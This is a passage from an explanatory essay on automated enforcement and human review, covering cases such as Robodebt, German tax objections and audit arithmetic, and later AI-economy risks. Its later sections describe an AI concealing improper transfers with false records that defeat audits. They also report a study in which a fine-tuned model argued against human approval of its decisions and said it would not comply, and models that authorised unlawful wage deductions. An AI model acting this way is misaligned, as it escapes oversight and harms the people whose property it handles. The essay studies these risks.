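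### Information, time, authority and incentives

| Case | What the reviewer saw | Time | Power to change the result | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An average, plus any papers the recipient could find | Too many inquiries for the staff | Tribunal members could cancel single debts | The budget counted on the recoveries |
| MiDAS, investigators' cases | Wage reports and a questionnaire, often unanswered | Not known | Staff applied the software's rules | Advisers wanted staff to find fraud more readily |
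| Robo-signing | The name and the figures | About a minute | Signers could refuse | Volume and deadlines |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A file without the reason for the flag | Not known | Narrow, under an all-or-nothing rule | Political demand to stop fraud |
| STIR | The risk indicator, transactions and tax data | About one order per working day, nationally | Full | Money can leave the account at once |
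| French pools | A photograph | Not known | Officials could discard the result | A mistaken letter costs little |

The French officials, more than any of the others, had evidence that could settle the question independently of the software, since anyone can see whether a photograph shows a pool. Michigan's investigators had to judge whether a claimant had meant to deceive, which they couldn't learn from a wage report. Giving them a whole day for each case would have helped little unless they also telephoned the claimant.

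The robo-signers' companies had the decisive information, but it was in files that the signers had no time to open. More time would have helped them, and so would a reason to use it. Stephan ran no obvious risk by signing, but refusing would have delayed his whole team's work.

French tax audits offer some evidence that officials' own knowledge is useful. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale cited a 2023 finding by the national audit court that data-matching produced 44% of the administration's audits but less than 14% of the taxes and penalties it set out to collect. The speaker added that in 2023, audits started by officials yielded nearly five times as much on average as those prompted by data mining. That may be because officials choose bigger taxpayers, however, and a cheap program that finds many small errors can still be worth running.

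Agencies have disclosed few override rates. One comes from Polish job centres, which once used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result and did so in about 0.6% of cases. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the program was objective.

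The finance minister must also check at least once a quarter how the head of the Polish revenue administration uses his power to block accounts. However, he and the regional heads order so few blocks that they could read every file. Their errors, as far as the courts have identified them, lay mostly in judging what the data proved. Regional and supreme court judges corrected those errors with general rulings, rather than by asking the officials to look harder. In 2022 they held that officials could block an account only because of a current fraud, so old transactions were no longer enough. The ministry reports that its analyses now cover only current periods. The tax losses that it attributes to the system's detections fell from 661 million złoty in 2020 to 244 million in 2024, which it explains by the change in case law.

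In 2017, Terry Carney gave the Australian department an equally general reason to stop. His rulings bound it only in the cases he decided. For more than two years, it complied with each ruling while its software kept averaging incomes.

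## What becomes of review when cases grow faster than reviewers?

Carney could cancel only the debts that reached his tribunal, while the software was sending notices to hundreds of thousands of people. Reviewers fall behind like this whenever the number of automated decisions grows much faster than the number of reviewers.

Suppose a tax office proposes a million levies a year and an official spends 15 minutes checking each one. A full-time official has about 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so the office needs 167 officials to do the 250,000 hours of checks. If better software lets the office propose ten million levies a year and it still has 167 officials, they can spend 90 seconds on each. To keep the 15 minutes, the office would have to hire another 1,500 officials.

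HMRC already counts 11.5 million smaller debts. Checking each one for 15 minutes would take about 1,900 officials working full time for a year.

A treasury could pay for this. At the earlier figure of $40 a check, ten million checks cost $400 million. If the average levy brings in $1,000, that is 4% of the money collected. The share rises as debts get smaller, and software makes it worthwhile to collect debts that were once too small to pursue.

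### What gives way

An office that doesn't hire may respond to a growing caseload by spending less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper by Naito (2026) on overloaded review, cites a finding that American patent examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotions cut their hours per application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. If Marta's reviewer had been similarly short of time, the tax office might have approved the levy on her account, and its records would still show that somebody had reviewed it.

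The office can instead keep the 15 minutes and let files wait. If its officials can decide a million cases a year and 1.2 million arrive, 600,000 files are waiting after three years, and a new one waits about seven months. Whom the delay hurts depends on whether enforcement is stayed until review. If the levy can't go out until somebody has checked it, the treasury waits for its money and has a reason to hire more reviewers. If the levy goes out first, the owner waits, and the office loses little by letting the queue grow.

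Another response is to make fewer cases eligible, for example by shortening deadlines, excluding small sums or replacing prior approval with review on request. Review on request greatly reduces the work. If 1% of the people subject to ten million levies object and each objection takes 15 minutes, 17 officials can handle them. But that works only if 99% of people don't object, and if 5% do, the office needs 83 officials.

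Germany's tax offices have not grown to meet demand. They had 98,667 full-time equivalents at work in 2017, according to a government answer to the Deutscher Bundestag (2024), the national parliament, and 96,901 in 2024, according to a later answer. Software does more of the work instead. *BdSt Bearbeitungscheck 2024*, from the German taxpayers' association (Bund der Steuerzahler), reports that 20.5% of tax returns were processed fully automatically in 2023 and almost 22% in 2024. In Baden-Württemberg, the share for income tax rose from 12.6% to 15.9% in two years, according to *Fact Sheet 2024* (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The average processing time there fell from 62 days to 50, which benefits people waiting for a refund.

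### When checking takes as long as doing

The 15-minute figure is also an assumption. A levy that depends on a tax number takes seconds to check, because a reviewer can compare two numbers without repeating anything the program did. Other decisions contain judgments that a reviewer can check only by making them again.

Suppose Marta gives her bakery to her daughter, and the tax office's software values the business at €412,000 from its accounts and the sale prices of similar bakeries. A reviewer can confirm the arithmetic in a minute and compare the figures with the accounts in half an hour. But he has to look for other bakeries himself to know whether the software chose the right ones for comparison, and that is most of a valuer's job. If a valuation by hand takes four hours and a proper check takes three and a half, the software saves only half an hour. An office that bought it to save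 time will probably settle for the half-hour check, which doesn't test the choice of bakeries.

Naito separates judging an output from responding to it. Better software doesn't necessarily shorten the response. An official who accepts an objection still has to correct the record, release the money and write to the owner, which takes as long as before.

Offices may therefore use software to check automated decisions. If 1% of ten million levies are wrong, 100,000 people are affected. An independent checking program that catches 90% of the errors leaves 10,000. But if the office uses the same model for both jobs, and the checker repeats the original mistake in 70% of the wrong cases, 73,000 errors remain even if it catches 90% of the rest.

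Buying the checker from another company may help less than expected. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. A checker that uses a different source of facts, such as the register of tax numbers, would protect Marta better than a second opinion on the same file.

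### Who asks, and how long they wait

German tax notices are a test case for review on request. A taxpayer has a month to file an objection (*Einspruch*), which is free. The tax office then re-examines the whole notice and may raise or lower the tax, as Cash.Online's *Fehler in der Steuererklärung?* explains. A taxpayer who wants only one point changed can apply for that alone.

Taxpayers filed 5.9 million objections in 2024, according to Cash.Online. Dieckert (2025), a firm's newsletter summarising the finance ministry's figures, reports that tax offices settled nearly 4.1 million that year, so the backlog grew by about 1.8 million. The offices granted relief in 68% of the settled cases and issued a formal decision in 12.7%. Only 1.1% went to court. Filings were down 40.4% from 2023, which implies about 9.9 million that year, when offices were sending out new property valuations.

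Germany's finance ministry, in *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2022), warns against concluding from the 68% success rate that the original notices were often wrong. An objection may succeed because the taxpayer found a receipt after filing her return, or sent in the return only after the office had estimated her income. The ministry also doesn't know how many notices the offices sent, so nobody can calculate what share of taxpayers objected.

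Take-up rates are available for the property-tax reform, in which tax offices revalued every property in the country. Municipalities have charged the new tax since 2025. By 31 March 2025, owners in Thuringia had filed 199,700 objections, equal to 18.2% of the notices, according to Thüringer Landtag's *Auswirkungen der Reform der Grundsteuer im Freistaat Thüringen*. The rate ranged from 15.5% at the Eisenach office to 32.1% at Altenburg. In North Rhine-Westphalia, owners of 6.7 million properties had filed about 1.5 million objections by early May 2024, according to a document of the state parliament (Landtag NRW). Fewer than 22% of owners objected, because one owner could file two objections, one to the value and one to the base amount that the office derived from it.

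These rates are high, but so far few owners have won relief. Across 16 of North Rhine-Westphalia's tax offices, owners filed about 270,000 objections and received relief in 27,600 cases, or roughly one in ten (Finanzverwaltung NRW, 2025). Düsseldorf's Altstadt office received objections to 27.7% of its valuations and granted relief in about 8% of cases. In Kleve, a small town near the Dutch border, only 13.9% of valuations drew an objection, but about 16% of objections succeeded. Owners in Kleve may have objected mainly to mistakes in their own files, while more owners in Düsseldorf may have objected to the method.

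Tax offices are putting objections to the valuation method on hold until the courts decide, but owners have to pay the tax in the meantime, as the Bund der Steuerzahler's *FAQ Grundsteuer* (2025) explains. The federal tax court upheld the method on 12 November 2025 in a dispute over notices dated 15 December 2022 (Bundesfinanzhof 2025). Owners' associations planned a constitutional complaint, and Haus & Grund advised members in *Grundsteuer für bebaute und unbebaute Grundstücke ab 2025* to keep their objections open. An owner who wants to prove that her house is worth less than its assessed value generally needs a full expert valuation and may not recover its cost.

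Delay also affects ordinary income tax. Bavaria had 335,340 open objections to income tax notices on 30 June 2026, and 157,391 of them were more than two years old, according to Antenne Bayern's *Gegen 335.340 Einkommensteuerbescheide laufen Einsprüche*. Cases in the specialist units that handle difficult objections rose from 54,527 at the end of 2022 to 71,994 in July 2026. Over roughly the same years, full-time posts fell from 451 in 2020 to 444. If all these posts are in the specialist units, each official has about 160 open cases. Some of the old files are probably waiting for a test case and need no work yet, so the figures overstate how far behind the officials are.

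In the Netherlands, owners object to only a few per cent of municipal property valuations in most years. By the early 2020s, agents working on a no-win-no-fee basis were filing roughly half of the objections on owners' behalf. The agents charged owners nothing and earned their money from the legal costs that the municipality had to pay when an objection succeeded. These costs could be several hundred euros in a dispute over a much smaller amount of tax.

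The agents reached owners who would not have objected on their own, but they had little reason to care whether a mistake mattered to the owner. Municipalities complained that they spent their time on mass-produced letters. Since January 2024, a Dutch statute has cut the municipality's payment to a quarter of the normal rate when the value changes, and to a tenth in some other cases. The municipality must also pay the owner instead of the agent. The cut makes review cheaper for the municipality but gives agents less reason to take on a small, justified complaint.

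American taxpayers have a reason to request a hearing on a tax levy, since the IRS generally can't levy while a timely request is pending. Even so, the IRS appeals office receives only tens of thousands of requests in a typical year, while the audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration covered levies on over two million taxpayers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one person may face many levies after a single notice. Courts side with the IRS in most of the cases that reach them, and a 2006 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found little evidence of procedural errors in the hearings. Many people who request a hearing do owe the tax and want time to pay.

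None of these figures measures how many people with a good case never asked for review. German owners had particular difficulty with the property tax because the tax office sent the valuation first and the municipality sent the bill afterwards, often two years later. Owners who noticed a problem only when the bill arrived had already missed the one-month deadline for objecting to the valuation.

Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard reported in 2022 that Black and Hispanic homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, were less likely than white homeowners to appeal their property valuations, less likely to win if they did, and received smaller reductions when they won. Review on request therefore corrected more of the errors that affected white owners than of those that affected Black and Hispanic owners.

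### Letters written by machines

Language models can help people who find official letters hard to answer. With a chatbot, Marta could turn the tax office's letter and her papers into a clear objection in a few minutes. In a field experiment in Dallas County, Texas, Brad Nathan, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Alejandro Zentner found that both the expected saving and the effort of filing affected whether households protested their property valuations. Chatbots reduce the effort, so more owners will probably ask for review, including some with good cases who would not have asked before.

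The office that issues a levy has to read every objection to it. Suppose an objection takes the owner five minutes to write with AI and an official an hour to review. If objections rise from 1% to 5% of ten million levies, the office's work rises from 100,000 hours to 500,000, or from 67 officials to 333. Longer letters add to the work, and some contain false claims. In *Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 British tax tribunal case, a woman appealing a penalty over the sale of a property cited nine decisions that an AI system had invented. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false, but someone still had to search for all nine.

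Official objection statistics generally don't record who or what wrote a letter, so the size of the effect is unknown. One hint comes from Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. A new law can produce a bigger surge than a new tool, as Germany's 2023 peak shows.

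Agencies have begun to use the same technology too. In 2024 Nevada's employment department arranged for a Google system to read the transcripts of unemployment appeals and draft decisions for a human referee to review. Officials said that writing a decision could take five minutes instead of several hours. A staff member at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, answered that the state would save that much time only if the referee's review was cursory. She had a point, because a careful referee still has to read the whole transcript and saves only the time spent writing. If the referee relies on the draft instead, they may never learn that it left out the claimant's best argument.

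If an owner's model writes the objection and the office's model writes the reply, the people responsible on each side may read only a summary. That might be acceptable for a missing receipt, since the office can check the claim against the document. But when the dispute is about whether Marta can afford to pay, her own account of her circumstances is the evidence, and a standard paragraph may make it look like every other letter.

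### Does overload make review nominal?

Naito's paper builds on an earlier argument that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. The condition for real review is

> V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time that one case needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If the left side is larger, some cases go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors.

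An office can miss a decline in the quality of review because it sees only the errors that somebody detects. Suppose 1% of a million levies are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The office knows of 8,000 mistakes, and reviewers miss 2,000. If volume triples at the same error rate and the overloaded reviewers catch only 30%, the office learns of 9,000 mistakes and reviewers miss 21,000. A manager comparing the two years would see the known error rate fall from 0.8% to 0.3%.

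If caseloads keep compounding, hiring only postpones the problem. When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff covers the growth for about 2.6 years. A lasting solution requires either staff that grows as fast as the load or a limit on the load. The mathematics is sound, though elementary, as Naito admits, and the paper presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions.

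Whether the argument applies depends on who controls the number of cases. Naito limits it to fields where anyone may submit and where no mechanical check can establish the right answer. A tax office decides how many levies to send, so if its reviewers can't keep up, it has chosen to send more than they can handle. But it has to accept every objection that arrives. The argument is therefore strongest for review on request, which Britain and other countries plan to rely on as they automate.

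The number of undecided objections at German tax offices fell from 6.9 million at the beginning of 2008 to 3.9 million at the beginning of 2014 and 2.4 million at the end of 2018, according to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's annual *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern* (editions for 2008, 2014 and 2019, published in 2009, 2015 and 2020). The offices received fewer objections, 3.5 million in 2014 compared with 5.3 million in 2008. They could also settle many at once. When a high court has decided a legal question, the tax authorities can reject every pending objection on that point with a single general order, though each taxpayer can still sue.

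A general order can settle a legal question that many cases share, but it doesn't help 100,000 people who each have a different mistake in their file. A backlog of individual errors is therefore much harder to clear than a backlog of constitutional complaints.

AI developers have data on how people respond when a machine asks for approval very often. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. The figure doesn't show how many they approved without reading, and most requests were presumably harmless. Anthropic gave the tedium of constant prompts as a reason for introducing a mode in which software screens the requests instead. Another Anthropic study that year found that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted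 it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from reviewing each step to overseeing the agent, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. However, a programmer can undo most mistakes and sees the results immediately, while an official who approves a levy usually doesn't see the empty account or the missed rent.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

Reviewing a selection of cases is the best answer to the capacity argument, because reviewers don't need to see every case to learn how a program is performing. Suppose an office draws 10,000 levies at random from its ten million and spends 15 minutes on each. That takes 2,500 hours, which is less than two officials work in a year. If they find 100 wrong levies, the office can be fairly confident that between 0.8% and 1.2% of all ten million are wrong. The sample would be just as informative if the program sent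 out a hundred million levies.

From that result, the office could estimate that its program wrongs roughly 100,000 people a year, which might be reason enough to stop it. But the sample would identify only 100 of them. Marta's chance of being in the sample is one in a thousand, so random selection helps her only if the office uses the result to change the program before it decides her case.

Risk-based selection aims to catch individual errors. Suppose the 5% of levies scored as most likely to be wrong contain 60% of the errors. Eighty-three officials can check these 500,000 cases, of which 60,000, or 12%, are wrong. This is a much better use of their time than checking a pool in which 1% are wrong, and it reduces the problem of mistaken reversals that arises when errors are rare. But the other 40,000 wrong levies go out without anyone checking them. If the program scores risk by how well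 the name and date of birth match, Marta's levy gets a low risk score because both match.

Offices can also define risk to suit themselves. A tax office loses money when a taxpayer claims too much but gains money when she forgets a deduction, so it could count only the first error as a risk. A risk score trained on past audits will mostly find the kinds of error that auditors used to look for.

Section 88 of the German Fiscal Code lets tax offices use automated risk management to decide which cases need further investigation. The offices must pick enough cases at random for full examination by officials, have officials check the cases that the system flags, let officials select any other case for examination, and review the system regularly. They must also consider facts in the taxpayer's favour. The section doesn't specify how many random cases are enough, and the offices may keep the details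 of the system secret so that people can't evade it.

Taxpayers can also select their own cases. Section 150(7) requires a free-text field on the return, and under section 155(4) an entry there sends the case to an official. The taxpayer doesn't have to show that the software would make a mistake, and the official looks at the case before the decision instead of after it.

With some changes, the rule could be a good model for levies. It applies to assessments, so it wouldn't have helped Marta, whose return was in order and who didn't know about the stranger's debt. A similar rule for collection would need a notice that reaches the right person and a simple reply, such as "this isn't my debt", that stops the levy until an official has looked at the case. It would also bring back the volume problem. If tax software filled in the free-text field on every return, the field would no longer separate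 unusual cases from ordinary ones.

Naito proposes to ration review openly. An institution would cap the hours its reviewers spend, score submissions by countable features such as length, and make people who exceed an allowance wait in person or online before each further submission. Lotteries are another option. The time left for each case would then be enough for a real review. Naito estimates that, under assumed conditions, the scheme would delay overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but that most of this advantage would disappear if people learned to get around the scoring within about six years.

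Rationing suits patent applications better than objections to levies. A company that files 200 applications can reasonably wait for some of them. Marta has one objection and no rent money, and the papers that prove her case make her letter longer. If an office rationed objections, it would have to leave her money where it was while she waited. It would be fairer for the office to ration its own levies first.

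### What a reviewer risks by disagreeing

Selection brings Jonas the right file, but he still has to be willing to reject the levy. Naito cites the scholar Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Jonas risks blame either way, but more if he overrules the program. If he follows it and it is wrong, he can say that it matched the name and that everybody relies on it, but if he overrules it and the debtor empties the account, he alone is responsible for the mistake.

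Evidence from medicine suggests that outsiders judge similarly. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to use an unusual treatment gave doctors no similar protection. Most levies are standard in this sense, so a cautious official would have reason to follow the program.

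A heavy workload can also push reviewers to decide in the individual's favor. In 2007 the US Social Security Administration asked the judges who hear disability appeals to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. Their association sued and argued that the target pressed them to grant benefits, since a refusal takes longer to write and the claimant can appeal it. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2015 because it was an employment dispute brought in the wrong forum, and did not decide whether the target had that effect. The same incentive may explain a small part of Germany's 68% relief rate, because an official can close a file quickly by agreeing with the taxpayer, while a formal rejection takes longer and may end in court.

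An overloaded reviewer tends to do whatever takes the least effort and attracts the least blame, and the office decides what that is. Nevada's referees would find it easiest to sign the draft. If the office's system required Jonas to enter evidence before a levy could go out, and released the account automatically when he didn't, his lack of time would delay the collection of some genuine debts but leave Marta's money alone. The treasury would then have a reason to want more reviewers.

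Rechecking a random sample of approvals would also help. If the office reported the errors this uncovered in the same table as mistaken reversals, an official who approves everything would no longer have a clean record.

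## Would human review keep owners in command if AI systems did most of the enforcing?

Jonas works in an office where people set the targets, a bank where people keep the accounts pays the levies, and a judge can order the money back. An economy in which AI systems did most of the work might have few such people in it. The argument that humans would stay in charge anyway, because they would own the capital, runs roughly as follows:

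1. People own the companies, land and machines that AI systems use to produce goods and services.
2. Registries, banks, courts and bailiffs enforce that ownership.
3. People can review what those institutions do and reverse it.
4. So people stay in command of the economy.

The claim that people can reverse automated levies could mean two things. The weaker meaning is that a person can reverse any given levy. This is roughly the right the law now gives individuals, though Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover the companies that hold much of the capital. For review to keep owners in command, people must be able to reverse all the transfers that matter, however many there are. An appeals office that decides 1,000 cases a week could review any one of a million levies, but it would need about 19 years to review them all.

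### One mistake, or thousands with the same cause

Review rights suit an isolated error because nearly everything else still works. If the tax office takes €3,000 from Marta's account by mistake, she notices that the money is missing. Her bank's records are accurate, her passport proves who she is, the reviewer has no stake in the program, and the bank will return the money if he tells it to.

If copies of one AI model ran the matching program, the bank's fraud checks and the land registry, a flaw in the model would appear in all three at once, and each might confirm the others' errors. Robodebt was a simple case of many errors with one cause, but people at least received notices by post and could complain about them.

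Departures from the rules are harder to deal with when they are concealed. An AI system might move assets without authorisation and keep records that make the transfers look proper. A program trained to collect money with few complaints could learn, without anyone planning it, to take €2 from each of a million accounts and label it a fee. Review on request would offer little protection against this €2 million loss, because few owners would ask for a review over €2.

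Advanced AI systems may or may not behave like this. But if they made only scattered, visible mistakes, ordinary review rights would protect owners fairly well, so the argument from ownership needs testing against the harder cases.

### What a random audit can find

An office can look for concealed transfers by auditing decisions at random, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If it audits 1% of decisions and there are ten improper transfers, the chance that it audits at least one of them is about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). With 300 improper transfers, the chance is about 95%. Random audits will therefore almost certainly include an improper transfer if a system makes them often, but probably not if it makes them rarely.

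This assumes that the auditor recognises an improper transfer when he sees one. If he recognises only some of them, the chance that he finds at least one is

> 1 − (1 − a × r)ⁿ,

where a is the share of decisions audited, r is the chance that he recognises an improper transfer in front of him, and n is the number of improper transfers. With a 1% audit the results are:

| Improper transfers | Auditor recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
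|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The table is too optimistic about concealment because it counts each audit as an independent chance to spot something. False records that fool the auditor once will probably fool him every time. If there is an even chance that the records are good enough to fool every auditor, the chance of finding at least one of 300 improper transfers is about 48%, and no number of further audits can raise it above 50%. More audits help the office detect careless concealment, but it needs a different source of facts to detect good concealment.

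An auditor can also find an improper transfer without recognizing that it is part of a pattern. Suppose the office makes a million decisions, of which 1% are wrong for ordinary reasons and another 300 are improper transfers. A 1% audit would find about 100 ordinary errors and three improper transfers. If the auditor only corrects those 103 decisions, 297 improper transfers remain. To find the rest, he has to notice that three of the errors sent money to the same recipient, and somebody has to search the other 990,000 decisions for more.

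Ten large transfers can matter more than 300 small ones, so an office can audit every transfer above some size, say €1 million, and a random 1% of the rest. To avoid the size rule, a system moving €10 million would have to split it up. If it made 1,000 transfers of €10,000, the chance that the random audit included at least one would be over 99.99%. The two rules together are much better than either alone, again provided that the auditor understands the transfers he reviews.

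### Where the reviewer gets the facts

Suppose the land registry shows that Marta sold her house in March. The deed carries her electronic signature, her bank's records show the payment coming in and going out again, and the tax office has a record of the sale. A reviewer who compares these records finds that they agree and confirms the sale. But if AI systems wrote all of them based on one false message, their agreement is no better evidence of a sale than that message. The reviewer would learn more by visiting Marta and asking her.

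In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for government in general. They argue that AI decisions might be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and that any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". A reviewer who asks an AI system to summarise a 9,000-page file already depends on AI in this way, although he can still check the file himself. He is worse off if another AI system compiled the file.

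Offices can reduce this dependence. They could keep a daily copy of the land register that the registry's software cannot alter, or telephone a small sample of sellers at numbers collected years earlier. These checks are slow, but useful because they don't pass through the system under review. A second AI system is a weaker check, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

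### Reversing a transfer that software carries out

Late review is less useful when an automated system acts quickly. If a program makes 1,000 transfers a minute and officials take half an hour to stop it, 30,000 transfers go through. Recipients may have spent the money or sold the property, and the law often protects a buyer who acted in good faith. An owner who wins her case might then get compensation instead of her house.

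A waiting period would solve much of this. American banks already hold levied money for 21 days, and a similar delay on large transfers would give people time to review them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work against such delays, because companies that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to those that don't. Their argument is more convincing for trading firms than for tax offices, which have no competitors. But states compete with one another, and a government might drop the delay if it thought the delay was slowing and weakening its economy.

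A reversal also has to take effect. A judge's order to return Marta's money does nothing until a person or program moves the money. At present a clerk can do it, and a bank manager who ignores the order can be punished. If software carries out reversals, the order becomes an input to a program, and it could fail for ordinary reasons. For example, the system might have no code for refunding a closed case, or the next weekly run might take the money again. An office can test for this by tracing a sample of reversals to the owners' accounts and checking a month later that the money is still there.

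Human review could also fail because an AI system resists the person giving the order. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested how models respond when people take away some of their autonomy. They fine-tuned (further trained) several models on sets of written principles, including one based on Aristotle's ethics that encouraged the model to act as a virtuous agent with its own dignity and projects, and another that encouraged it to accept human authority.

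In one scenario, a "virtuous" model based on Qwen3.5-35B played a document-review agent at a fictional law firm. It decided, without human sign-off, which documents the firm could keep confidential in a lawsuit. Lawyers checked about 2% of its decisions each week and agreed with 99.1% of those. Another AI model, playing a junior partner, gave a deliberately weak reason why a person should approve every decision.

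The reviewing model proposed a small trial instead. When asked to argue against approval, it said that human checks would take weeks, that reviewers disagree with one another, and that the high agreement rate made the checks pointless. When asked whether it would comply if the firm adopted the policy, it said no. When the partner threatened to build a technical gate, it said it would push for an exception for urgent documents.

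Some of its arguments were reasonable, and a human manager might make the same ones. They also resemble the cost-benefit argument against hearings, which holds that an accurate program should be checked less. One matter at this firm had 412,000 documents. At a disagreement rate of 0.9%, a lawyer would have decided about 3,700 of them differently, and a 2% spot check would have shown the firm about 74 of those.

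This was one conversation with a model that researchers had trained for the purpose, so it is not evidence that deployed systems behave this way. In the ten scenarios about oversight, the virtuous model resisted only slightly more than the subordinate one (6.6 against 5.65 on a ten-point scale), and the gap could easily be due to chance.

In a larger test, each model learned from its inbox that a reviewer would have to approve its actions. The virtuous Qwen model objected in 36% of runs and the subordinate one in about 14%. A version with neither set of principles objected in 42%, so the principles about virtue did not cause the objections. These figures include runs in which the model only asked managers to reconsider, which an office might well want from its software.

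Another result from the same study matters more for owners. In one scenario, a logistics company ordered the model to authorise a deduction from wages its drivers had already earned, although the company's own lawyer had said in writing that this was unlawful. The subordinate Qwen model authorised it in 71% of runs and the virtuous one in 4%. The model that accepted human approval more readily was also much more likely to take people's money when a human told it to. The virtuous version's better behaviour did not carry over to a second base model, Mistral-Large, where it too authorised the deduction in over 80% of runs. The results on both base models give owners little reason to expect that obedient software will protect their property.

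### Officials who can refuse

Collecting a levy used to require people, and those people could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues put great weight on this. They argue that laws stay tied to human interests partly because humans interpret and enforce them, use discretion, and can refuse orders. They add that a state has reasons to treat its people tolerably because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. They compare a state that lives off AI profits to one that lives off oil and has less need to listen to its citizens.

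In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many others to cooperate. Those people could refuse, and replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would remove that check. They also warn of AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but really serve one person. They discuss the seizure of state power, but it is a short inference that a leader who no longer needed human bailiffs could seize an opponent's house more easily.

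The chance that people would refuse to enforce an order gave owners little protection against ordinary errors, as Michigan's investigators and the robo-signers showed. But people may still refuse a plainly monstrous order, such as emptying the accounts of everybody who signed a petition. A right to have one levy reviewed would not replace that check on the worst abuses of enforcement.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some of this check into the software by designing AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that agents would obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any official power. This would apply to tax offices, because a levy is an exercise of official power. A law-following agent would not authorise the wage deduction, or a levy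 without the required notice, and it would carry out a court's order to refund.

The proposal for law-following AI agents is still at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call such agents a "plausibly desirable form of AI technology". An agent has to know what the law requires, and one that took its view of the law from the department behind Robodebt would have sent the same notices. If a legislature passed a law taking property without fair compensation, a law-following agent would presumably carry it out unless a higher law forbade it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to help draft and interpret legislation as well, which would weaken human control over the law the agents follow.

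Somebody also has to pay when an AI agent breaks the rules. In a critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) says the proposal's central innovation is to give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. If such an agent owned nothing, Marta could not collect on a judgment against it, and she would have to sue the tax office that used it.

### Would AI systems respect property?

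Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, for the sake of human safety. Without such rights, they argue, humans and powerful AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both sides. Rights would make many small trades possible. Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), an earlier version of the article, states that the gains from trade "far exceed those from war". A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI points out that corporations and nation-states already have similar rights.

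Peace between AI systems and human owners depends on whether the AI systems gain more from trade than from seizing human assets. Suppose they could seize assets worth 60 at once, or trade with humans and gain 8 a year indefinitely. If they value a gain next year 10% less than one today, the trade is worth about 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80, so they do better by trading. If the trade brings in only 5 a year, it is worth about 50, which is less than they would gain by seizing the assets.

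AI systems' yearly gain from respecting human ownership has to come from something that humans do. If AI systems pay rent to use human land, seizing it would save them the rent and leave them with the land. Ownership alone therefore gives them a reason to seize the land, and the deterrent is the human work, knowledge or cooperation they would lose by doing so. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because that side's time is still limited, but the gain may be small.

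Salib and Goldstein are concerned with conflict between humans and AIs. Contracts between the two need a court that both sides obey, which raises the question of who would run that court's software. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that if AI systems use the same legal system as humans to settle disputes with each other, they have reason to leave human property alone, because attacking it would endanger a system they need. This is probably the best case for expecting property to survive advanced AI. It is weaker if AI systems can tell human owners from other owners without difficulty, since they could then keep the courts for one another and stop honouring human titles.

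Others expect property to survive and worry about who will own it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), an essay published under the name L Rudolf L, argues that AI able to replace workers would let money buy results that once required persuading talented people. This requires someone to enforce property titles. Beren Millidge answered in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs without having their land confiscated.

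Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about wealth. People might keep high incomes from capital while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. Owners in that economy would have no wrongful levy to challenge, so review rights would have nothing to correct. Owning capital therefore might not keep people in command, even if enforcement works perfectly. For the case where enforcement fails, Kulveit and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether competition from AI could leave people too weak to preserve their property rights.

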